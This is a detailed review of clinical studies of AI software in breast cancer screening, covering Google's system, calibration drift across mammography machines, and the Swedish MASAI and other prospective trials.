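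In the American data, the software's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower. The reductions in the British data were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points. British first readers recall about half as many women as American radiologists do, which leaves less room to reduce false positives. McKinney and colleagues also had six radiologists read a set of cases in an experiment. The software's AUC was 0.115 higher than their average, a large difference, but radiologists may not read as well in such experiments as they do in the clinic.

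McKinney and colleagues then simulated British double reading. If the software's result matched the first reader's decision, that decision stood. Otherwise, the human second reader's opinion counted as usual. The simulated process was non-inferior to ordinary double reading and cut the second reader's work by 88%. The first reader still read everything, so this saved about 44% of all first and second readings.

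### The dispute over reproducibility

Nine months later, the same journal published an objection by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They pointed out that Google had not released its computer code and that the written description was not detailed enough to replace it. For two of the system's three networks, Google's paper did not give the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, or the number of training rounds. It also left out the settings for the random alterations made to the training images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues called the result "a promotion of a closed technology". They argued that if Google could not share patients' images, it could at least publish the software's predictions alongside the true outcomes, or let a few independent investigators check the analysis.

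In their reply, McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They noted that other researchers could apply for the British images, which came from OPTIMAM, a research database that Google had helped to fund. The American images belonged to a hospital system. Most of the code built on programs that Google had already made public, and much of the rest only moved data around Google's own computers. They refused to release the trained network because, they wrote, regulators would probably class it as a medical device and its weights might reveal information about the patients in the training data. They also argued that developing such products has to remain financially sustainable.

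The addendum answered the complaint about settings, but the refusal left a more serious problem. A hospital needs to test the finished network on its own mammograms, not retrain it, and nobody could run that test without Google's cooperation. Publishing the scores with the outcomes would have let outsiders recalculate the results, but the reply contained only a general caution about sharing material derived from patient data.

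Two studies from March 2026 fill part of this gap. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, paid for the research programme. Health service staff worked on both studies, and the researchers also included employees of Google, which supplied the system.

### Five screening services and 39 months of follow-up

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.2 of the system on past examinations from Cornwall, Leicester, Oxford, south-west London and west London. They selected 25,000 women from each service, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and 115,973 remained after exclusions.

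The new version still has three parts. One network scores the whole examination, a second draws boxes around suspicious areas, and a third combines their outputs into a score for each box. The highest box score becomes the woman's score, so one false box is enough to flag her. The researchers chose a separate operating threshold for each service, using that service's earlier examinations.

Follow-up lasted 39 months, which covers the three years between invitations and three months for late appointments. Women whose cancer appeared only at the next screening therefore counted as having cancer at the first one.

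| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Share flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening under study | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The software's sensitivity was 0.541 and the first reader's was 0.437. Both would be higher by the usual count, because longer follow-up lowers measured sensitivity, as in the earlier comparison of English and American screening. A reader who found all 876 cancers diagnosed at that screening and no others would have found 876 of 2,001, a sensitivity of 0.438. These figures are useful for comparing readers on the same women, but not for comparison with studies that followed women for a year.

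Part of the software's lead of ten percentage points comes from how the comparison was set up. Double reading had failed to diagnose 1,125 of the 2,001 cancers, so human readers were bound to do badly on those, much as in the Danish screening data. However, a better reader ought to find these cancers earlier, and the software flagged a quarter of them.

A flag helps only if it leads doctors to the tumour. Among the interval cancers that the software flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the tumour itself in only 58.1%. About one in seven of all interval cancers therefore had a mark in the right place. The proportion was similar for cancers found at the next screening. Some of the other flags may have been correct by chance, since a spurious mark counts as a success in an analysis by woman if she later develops cancer.

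Specificity was 0.943 for the software and 0.952 for the first reader. The difference was well within the non-inferiority margin of five percentage points that Kelly and colleagues had set, but that margin is very loose for specificity. The first reader raised 48 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and a system could have raised almost 98 and still passed. The software raised 57, about a fifth more. Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that small changes in specificity can hide large relative increases in unnecessary tests.

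These extra false alarms were concentrated among women who had been screened before. The overall recall rates imply that at later screenings the software flagged about 6.4% of women and the first reader about 4.5%. At first screenings, the software flagged 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%. The software's detection rate at first screenings was slightly higher (10.0 against 9.2 per 1,000), but the difference could be due to chance. At later screenings, readers have the advantage of earlier mammograms, which this software does not use.

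Kelly and colleagues found no consistent gap between groups defined by age, ethnicity, breast density or deprivation. The software did not meet the non-inferiority margin for women of mixed ethnicity, but that group had only 21 cancers. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would require 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group.

The researchers also simulated using the software as the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, while arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. Total reading time fell by 32.1% if each arbitration is counted as five ordinary readings. The number of women with cancer flagged by at least one reader rose from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000. The 10.2 figure assumes that arbitrators would not dismiss any of the software's correct flags.

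### What arbitration did to the advantage

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared two versions of screening on the same examinations. It covers 50,000 women from two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. One version used the opinions of the original first and second readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the software.

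One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sends cases that both readers want to recall. These rules produced 8,732 arbitration cases, 3,449 from the human version and 5,283 from the software version. Pairs drawn from 22 accredited readers decided every case afresh. This took more work than reusing the original arbitration decisions for the human version, but it meant that both versions went through an experiment.

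| | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | Human and software, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Overall sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

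Before arbitration, the reading process with the software had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human-only process. After arbitration the difference was nine, which could easily be chance. Sensitivity and specificity both met the five-point non-inferiority margin. Reading time fell by an estimated 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, but the software did not find cancers noticeably earlier.

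The arbitrators also dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original human process had found, so even experienced panels can reach different decisions on the same mammograms. The difference of nine cancers is smaller than this variation.

Arbitration removed most of the software's advantage because other human readers had already judged the extra cancers it found to be normal, and an arbitrator looking at the same image is likely to agree with them. The arbitrators overruled 93 of the software's correct recalls, 80 of which were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. Specialists had marked the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases. The software had missed that location completely in 36 of the 84, so an arbitrator who found nothing harmful in the area it marked was right about that area.

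In another 20 cases, a correct mark appeared alongside wrong ones. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software's opinion. An area that had not changed in three years may have reassured the arbitrators, and they may have discounted the software because they knew it had not seen the earlier images. The system showed boxes without a score or a reason, so readers could not tell a high-confidence mark from a marginal one. In a survey at the end, 15 of 21 readers chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five grades, and 12 thought the software flagged too many calcifications.

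The arbitrators overruled the software's recall of 2,400 women, 93 of whom had cancer. That is 3.9%, against 18% of those recalled in the human version. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 unnecessary appointments for each woman with cancer, and some of the software's marks would have sent doctors to the wrong place. The arbitrators' scepticism was reasonable given what they could see. Better marks, a displayed score, the use of earlier mammograms or daily experience with the software might reduce that scepticism, which prospective trials such as Britain's EDITH could test.

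*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the two studies, describes the 93 overruled recalls as mistakes by the panels. Its conclusion lists "increasing cancer detection rates" as a potential benefit, but the evidence for an increase comes from the software's individual readings, and the increase was not significant after arbitration.

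*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the workload from such flags in live screening. Software sent 1,345 examinations, 12.4% of the total, to senior readers for an additional look. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The readers dismissed more than half of the flags after checking earlier mammograms, and reviewing most flags took no longer than a routine reading. A stricter threshold would have sent them 896 examinations and caught ten of the 11 cancers. The looser threshold therefore required 449 more readings and ten more recalls to find one more cancer.

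### The live run in London

Past examinations cannot show whether a threshold chosen on old images still suits new ones. Between late November 2023 and early February 2024, Kelly and colleagues therefore connected Google's system to 12 screening sites run by the south-west and west London services. In this observational run, the software scored mammograms as they arrived but did not influence any woman's care.

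A computer at each service collected new mammograms, replaced the women's identities with codes and passed the images to Google's system. The software's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came after a median of just over two days. The researchers included 9,266 of 10,878 examinations. The system's rules automatically left out women with implants, examinations with missing or extra images, and several other groups. If those rules account for most of the 15% of examinations not included, a clinic would need two human readers for a larger share of women than the 8.7% in the arbitration study.

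The first thresholds came from data collected around 2016. Cancer outcomes take months or years to become known, so after about two weeks the researchers compared recall rates instead. They wanted the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and to produce less than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. It was flagging far too many women, so they raised the thresholds.

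| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software had flagged 6.5% of women across the five services in the older data. The new threshold brought service 1 to the edge of the two-point limit. At service 2, the software's rate was still more than five points above the first readers' rate, so one adjustment based on two weeks of data was not enough there.

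Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. The strongest candidate is the change in mammography machines. Among the older examinations, the software flagged 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on the Lorad Selenia, made by the American company Hologic, but 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. Clinics had since introduced more of the newer machines, so the original threshold was set mostly on a type of image that was becoming less common.

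The readers had also become more specific, particularly at service 2, which would widen the gap between them and the software without changing what the software flagged. The researchers also mention that cancer was more common in the second period than in the first, but this can have had little influence on recall, because screening found cancer in only 73 women (0.8%) in the whole run. The study was not designed to separate these causes, and the women imaged on the two Hologic models may have differed in other ways.

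The software's AUC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both the live run and the older data. This suggests that it still ranked cancers above normal mammograms and that only the threshold was wrong. But the live figure is based on 73 cancers, all of which the ordinary human process had already found. Follow-up lasted three months, so the run could not show whether the software still flagged a quarter of interval cancers.

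### How a small shift in scores changes the recall rate

If the scores of women without cancer follow a standard normal curve (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of these women. If a new machine raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.14 above the new average, and the software flags 12.7%, about 2.5 times as many false alarms. A shift of that size would be hard to notice in any individual score. In the same simplified model, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation would account for the rise from 6.5% to roughly 12% in London.

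In this example, women with cancer have scores with the same spread around an average of 2.5. At the original threshold, the software catches 80.5% of their cancers.

| Situation | Threshold | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1.64 | 5.0% | 80.5% | 0.96 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 1.64 | 12.7% | 91.3% | 0.96 |
| Same, threshold reset | 2.14 | 5.0% | 80.5% | 0.96 |
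| Only healthy scores rise by 0.5 | 1.64 | 12.7% | 80.5% | 0.92 |
| Same, threshold reset | 2.14 | 5.0% | 64.1% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.6% | 64.1% | 0.96 |

If all the scores shift by the same amount, a new threshold restores both the recall rate and sensitivity. If only the scores of healthy women rise, perhaps because the new images contain texture that the network mistakes for disease, the recall rate increases by the same amount as in the first case. Resetting the threshold then brings the recall rate back to 5% but lowers sensitivity by 16 percentage points. A clinic that monitors only its recall rate cannot distinguish between the two cases, so it also needs scores from women known to have cancer.

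A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise, because clinics may mistake the drop in flags for an improvement. Clinics soon notice a rise, because the software flags too many women for recall and the arbitrators are overwhelmed.

A service can detect a change in recall rate quickly. In 500 examinations, software that normally flags 6.5% of women will flag about 32, and usually between 22 and 43. If the true rate has risen to 12%, it will flag about 60, so a busy service could spot the change within days. The same 500 examinations contain four or five cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. Smaller changes in recall rate take longer to detect, and Kelly and colleagues found that both the women screened and the results varied considerably from week to week.

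### Scotland: the same machine and a software upgrade

Researchers in Aberdeen had already run into this problem with Mia, a commercial system from the British company Kheiron. They tested it on 55,916 past examinations from the Grampian region's screening service, dated April 2016 to March 2019. All five mammography machines were Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, the model under suspicion in London. Mia's developers had used images from the older Lorad Selenia but had not tested the system on the newer machine.

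At its preset threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women. It caught 97.3% of the cancers found at screening, but its specificity was only 52.7%. Its AUC was 0.95, so the system could separate cancers from normal mammograms, but the threshold was wrong for these images.

The researchers gave Kheiron a calibration sample of 16,204 examinations, from which it calculated a new threshold. They plotted the monthly recall rates and found that the rate at four of the machines had jumped, each on a different date. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia had not changed, but it flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

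This is stronger evidence about cause than the London run provides. A change in the women screened or in local practice would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, but here the jump came on each machine after its upgrade. The human first readers' sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, so nobody reading the images would have had reason to suspect a problem.

Kheiron then set one threshold for images from before the upgrade and a higher one for those from after it. On 45,444 examinations outside the calibration sample, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and found 91.4% of the cancers detected at screening. The first readers had recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), a higher share than Google's system did, though it flagged twice as many women. The British programme regards a recall rate below 9% after arbitration as acceptable.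 Mia could therefore work there only alongside human readers, as its maker recommends.

The calibration sample included 200 women with confirmed cancer. At Grampian's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting that many takes about 25,000 examinations, or more than a year of screening there. The upgrade was too recent for the newer images to include enough cancers, so the researchers had to find 35 more for the company. Google's approach in London needed only two weeks because it relied on recall rates, but recall rates cannot confirm that sensitivity was maintained after the change. After an upgrade, a clinic probably has to reset the threshold quickly using recall rates, then check sensitivity once it has enough confirmed cancers.

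### When a new threshold is not enough

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a machine on which resetting the threshold did not solve the problem. They ran a third product, iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The median score was 10 on a Siemens machine, 8 on a GE machine and 3 on a Philips machine, and the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors.

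With a single threshold of 23 for all machines, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations and 5.0% of the Philips ones. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and GE images but 65.7% on Philips images.

Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the overall share of examinations flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. Sensitivity on the Philips machine rose to 77.1%, still below the 94.3% reached there by the two human readers and their consensus meeting. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 28 on Philips images, compared with about 75 on the other two machines, so the scores of cancers and normal mammograms were much closer together. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines.

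The Philips result comes from 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The researchers also used the Youden index to choose each threshold with data from the same women they used to measure performance, which inflates the results.

An iCAD executive said the company had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. In Google's training data, described in the arbitration study, 88.7% of the examinations came from Hologic machines, 9.6% from GE and 0.9% from Siemens. About 16% of the machines in the English programme are Siemens models. In the arbitration study, sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the software than with two human readers. But the Siemens group had only 35 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent results across manufacturers in their larger study, where one of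 the five services used only Siemens machines. The concern about Siemens images is therefore unproven, though a service that uses Siemens machines has good reason to test the software on its own mammograms first.

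## The MASAI randomised trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI software in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women attending screening in southern Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with a commercial AI system. The researchers published a safety check in 2023. In 2025 they reported the number of cancers found at screening, and in January 2026 the number of interval cancers. The Swedish Cancer Society and public funders paid for the work.

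### Women, readers and software

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to mammography screening, every 18 months until they turn 55 and every two years afterwards. Women with a moderate hereditary risk or a history of breast cancer are screened every year, some up to age 80. MASAI accepted all these women at four sites (Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg) unless they opted out. Only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out, so the participants were close to an ordinary screening population.

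Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the randomisation in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After a radiographer had taken the mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to one of the two groups. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew which group it was in, but the radiologists did.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in the region. In the other group, Transpara, a system made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each mammogram before anyone read it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a CNN. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries to build it. Some of the cancers outlined in this data come from earlier mammograms on which radiologists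 had missed a visible tumour. This partly corrects the usual bias towards cancers that a radiologist noticed.

The scores run from 1 to 10, and the company calibrated them so that each would cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first looked at the mammogram unaided, then displayed the software's marks on suspicious areas. The archive also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, they could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

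Lång and colleagues tried to use automation bias, which many designers of such systems try to limit. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw readers change their threshold in this way in an experiment where half the cases were cancers.

Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Fourteen had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and twelve read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The one radiologist with less than two years of experience was not allowed to read alone. Before each session, every radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

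### The 2023 safety analysis

Giving most mammograms to a single reader could have lowered the number of cancers found, so Lång and colleagues planned a check after 80,000 women. They expected about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group and set 3 per 1,000 as the lowest acceptable rate with the software. This was a low limit, since detection could have fallen by a third from the expected rate and still met it.

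Screening found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the software group (6.1 per 1,000), well above the trial's safety minimum of 3 per 1,000. It found 203 among 40,024 women in the control group (5.1 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 1.2, with a p-value of 0.052, so the increase could have been due to chance. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in each group. The trial continued, and the researchers published how the cancers were distributed across the software's scores.

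| Score | Women | Share of women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 76.2% | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 15.9% | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 7.2% | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | 0.8% | 0 | – |

Examinations that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers found. Three quarters of the women scored 1 to 7, and six of the cancers were in this group, which is why the trials in the next section let software clear some examinations without a radiologist. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination. But the table lists only cancers that led to a recall. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 has less reason to search hard, and a tumour missed at that point would appear only later, as an interval cancer.

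Only 7.2% of women had a score of 10, although the calibration should have produced about 10%. Transpara's scores were therefore lower in Malmö than in the data its maker had used to set the scale. Fewer women than planned had a second reader, and there is no sign that this did much harm. But a programme that decides by score alone which examinations get a second reader can't be sure how many there will be.

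The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

### More cancers and fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the results for all the women.

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
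| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |

The cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the software group and found 76 more cancers, so there were almost no additional false alarms. Few studies of this software show such a large gain in detection with so few extra false alarms.

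Readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44.2%, from 2.07 to 1.15 per woman. Nobody timed them, but if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours for 53,000 women. The actual saving may be smaller, because a radiologist reading alone may take longer over a difficult mammogram.

The extra cancer detections may have been kept in MASAI but lost in Google's arbitration study because the MASAI radiologists saw the AI's score and marks while they were still deciding, not after a colleague had judged the mammogram normal. The two studies also used different software, readers and recall rates, so this explanation remains a guess.

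### Why the main outcome was interval cancers

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, with two years of follow-up for women who had reached their last scheduled screening. Cancers found at screening were a secondary outcome.

Screening aims to prevent deaths, but a trial that counts deaths needs many thousands of participants and lasts 5 to 15 years, according to *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024). By then a clinic would have replaced the software several times. Researchers therefore look for an outcome that they can measure earlier and that rises and falls with deaths.

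Interval cancers are a useful outcome to measure because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so finding them sooner ought to matter. Counting them also avoids the ambiguity of the detection rate, which rises when screening finds harmless tumours, because such findings cannot lower the number of interval cancers.

*Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* notes that in the old randomised trials of mammography, a low interval cancer rate was one of several predictors of a later fall in deaths. It also gives Copenhagen's lower interval cancer rate as the probable reason that deaths fell more among screened women there than in Funen, the other early Danish programme.

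Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Webb and colleagues would probably be more reserved. They call an endpoint a surrogate only if a change in it is both necessary and sufficient for a change in deaths, a standard few measures could meet. They also hold that evidence from one screening test does not carry over to another. However, they distinguish trials of a new screening test from trials of an updated version of a proven one, which favours MASAI because there is already trial evidence that mammography reduces deaths, and MASAI changed only how people read the images. Bowel screening moved to a newer stool test on similar grounds, without direct evidence of its effect on deaths.

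None of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the effect on them as unknown.

### Not much worse, and perhaps no better

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the primary outcome. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the control group. Multiplying by group size gives about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

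A non-inferiority trial only has to rule out a loss larger than a set margin, rather than find a difference between two methods. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, an increase they were prepared to accept because the software reduced the number of readings. Given the control group's rate, that allows 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000, or about 112 in the software group. The upper confidence limit of 1.18 corresponds to about 110 and is below the margin of 1.20, so reading with the software is non-inferior.

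To show that the software reduced interval cancers, the upper limit of the rate ratio's confidence interval would have had to be below 1.00. The 12% fall that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* leads with, and that newspapers repeated, is therefore compatible with no effect. If the software made no difference, the 175 interval cancers would still split between the groups at least this unevenly about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The software group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the confidence interval as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

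Some coverage overstated the trial's results. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, and Live Science wrote that the trial had shown better outcomes for patients with breast cancer, which the trial did not measure.

The confidence interval is wide because so few women had an interval cancer. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

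√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151.

The logarithm of the ratio is −0.129. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.151 gives −0.426 and 0.168, and converting these back gives 0.65 and 1.18, the published limits. The more than 105,000 women without an interval cancer hardly affect the calculation. With 84 interval cancers in the software group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21, above the trial's margin.

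On this arithmetic, the trial could show non-inferiority only if the observed ratio was below about 0.89, a much stricter requirement than "up to 20% worse" suggests. If the software truly made no difference, a trial with 175 interval cancers would have had less than a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority. Lång and colleagues had planned for a chance of at least 80%, which with so few events would have required a true reduction of about a fifth in the interval cancer rate.

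A trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of showing that a 12% fall in interval cancers is real. At MASAI's rates, that would take nearly 1.2 million women. In England, where interval cancers reach about 3 per 1,000 women over three years, it would take roughly 640,000, slightly fewer than CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives for the EDITH trial.

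The interval cancers in the software group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise stage T2 or above (38 against 48), and fewer were of subtypes more aggressive than luminal A (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. By the same approximation as before, the largest contrast, in the aggressive subtypes, has a ratio of 0.73 and an interval from about 0.49 to 1.08. All three comparisons favour the software group, which is encouraging, but they are not independent because they describe overlapping sets of the same 175 cancers.

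Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, so software can prevent only some of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a model that uses the same score bands as Transpara had marked the cancer's location on the earlier screening images in 35% of 46 cases. If MASAI's interval cancers were similar, acting on every correct mark would have prevented about a third of them.

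### Sensitivity and overdiagnosis

Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the software group, a sensitivity of 80.5%, and 262 of 355 in the control group, a sensitivity of 73.8% (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues report a similar gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers but not in situ ones.

Most of that gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the fall in interval cancers. With the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the software group would still have had a sensitivity of 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Finding more tumours at screening raises sensitivity even if the extra tumours would never have caused harm, so a significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds.

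Randomisation should have put about the same number of tumours in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the software group. The software helped to find 76 more at screening, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the surplus. The rest must be tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the trial's follow-up, or never.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of tumours that would never have caused symptoms. In situ cancers, which have not spread out of the duct or lobule where they began, are a particular concern because some low-grade ones never progress. Older computer-aided detection had a poor record on overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues cite an American study in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after the technology was introduced, with no matching rise in invasive cancers.

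Of the 23 extra in situ cancers found with AI support in MASAI, 12 were high-grade and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The 53 extra invasive cancers were mostly small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 21 were of aggressive subtypes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit, not overdiagnosis.

The grades and subtypes support the panel, but tumour size and lymph node status are inconclusive because overdiagnosed invasive cancers are also small and confined to the breast. Webb and colleagues advise against using early-stage cancers as an outcome because their number can rise without any later fall in advanced disease or deaths. Similarly, tomosynthesis finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues note that nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

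Overdiagnosis in ordinary screening may be rare. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate that 3.7% of cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed. That is an average over all such cancers, and the rate could be different for those that only software detects.

The next screening round should help show whether the software led to overdiagnosis. If it only found cancers earlier, the women in that group should have fewer left to find next time. Lång told AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study that round and the longer-term number of advanced cancers. The headline is wrong, since the software group had fewer interval cancers. This comparison works only if radiologists also read the control group's next mammograms without software. Otherwise the software will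 find the same kind of harmless tumours in those women one round later, and the two groups' totals will end up similar whether or not there was overdiagnosis. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, which could make such a comparison difficult.

### How far the result carries

MASAI tested one version of one product on one model of GE machine, in one reading unit. Lång and colleagues accept this limit but expect technical differences to matter less than differences between radiologists. The Swiss results in the previous section count against this, because another product did much worse on one make of machine even with its own threshold. Wendie Berg, an American radiologist whom Hall interviewed, replies that researchers have tested Transpara widely on other populations and machines. Those tests are useful, but they measured the software, not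 a screening programme built around it.

Transpara has also changed since MASAI. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. The two versions gave that score to similar shares of interval cancers, 44.5% and 45.0%. An upgrade would probably not make MASAI's results worse, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent more interval cancers. The researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions on them.

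MASAI's readers were experienced, and a service with many new radiologists might do worse when most mammograms have a single human reader. Clinics in the United States already use one reader per mammogram, so they cannot learn from MASAI's comparison with double reading what they would gain by adding software.

The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), lists this among the trial's limitations, although he regards the fall in interval cancers as a clinically relevant gain. The consistent results across age and breast density are somewhat reassuring, because density is one of the likelier reasons results might differ between ethnic groups. But with 175 interval cancers, the trial could not have shown a difference for a small minority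 even if the researchers had recorded ethnicity.

The result also applies only to the reading procedure as a whole. The radiologists saw the software's scores and marks, had instructions for the highest-scoring 1% of examinations and knew which group they were reading, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these factors. A programme that used Transpara to replace the second reader, or hid the scores until the consensus meeting, would be using the software in a way the trial did not test. Lång's team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without knowing the score.

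## Software as an independent reader: the Spanish AITIC trial and Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Two other prospective trials gave software a larger role. In ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, software replaced one or both radiologists. In AITIC, in the Spanish city of Córdoba, software cleared low-scoring mammograms without any human reading. Both trials used a paired design, which means they put every mammogram through both the old and new pathways instead of randomising women between the two. They acted on a suspicion from either pathway.

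### How a paired trial works

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial. Two radiologists and the software each judged every mammogram without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three found it abnormal, two radiologists decided at a consensus meeting whether to recall the woman. The researchers recorded which readers flagged each mammogram, so they could later work out what any combination of readers would have found. A cancer counts for "one radiologist plus software" if either one flagged it and the consensus meeting then recalled the woman.

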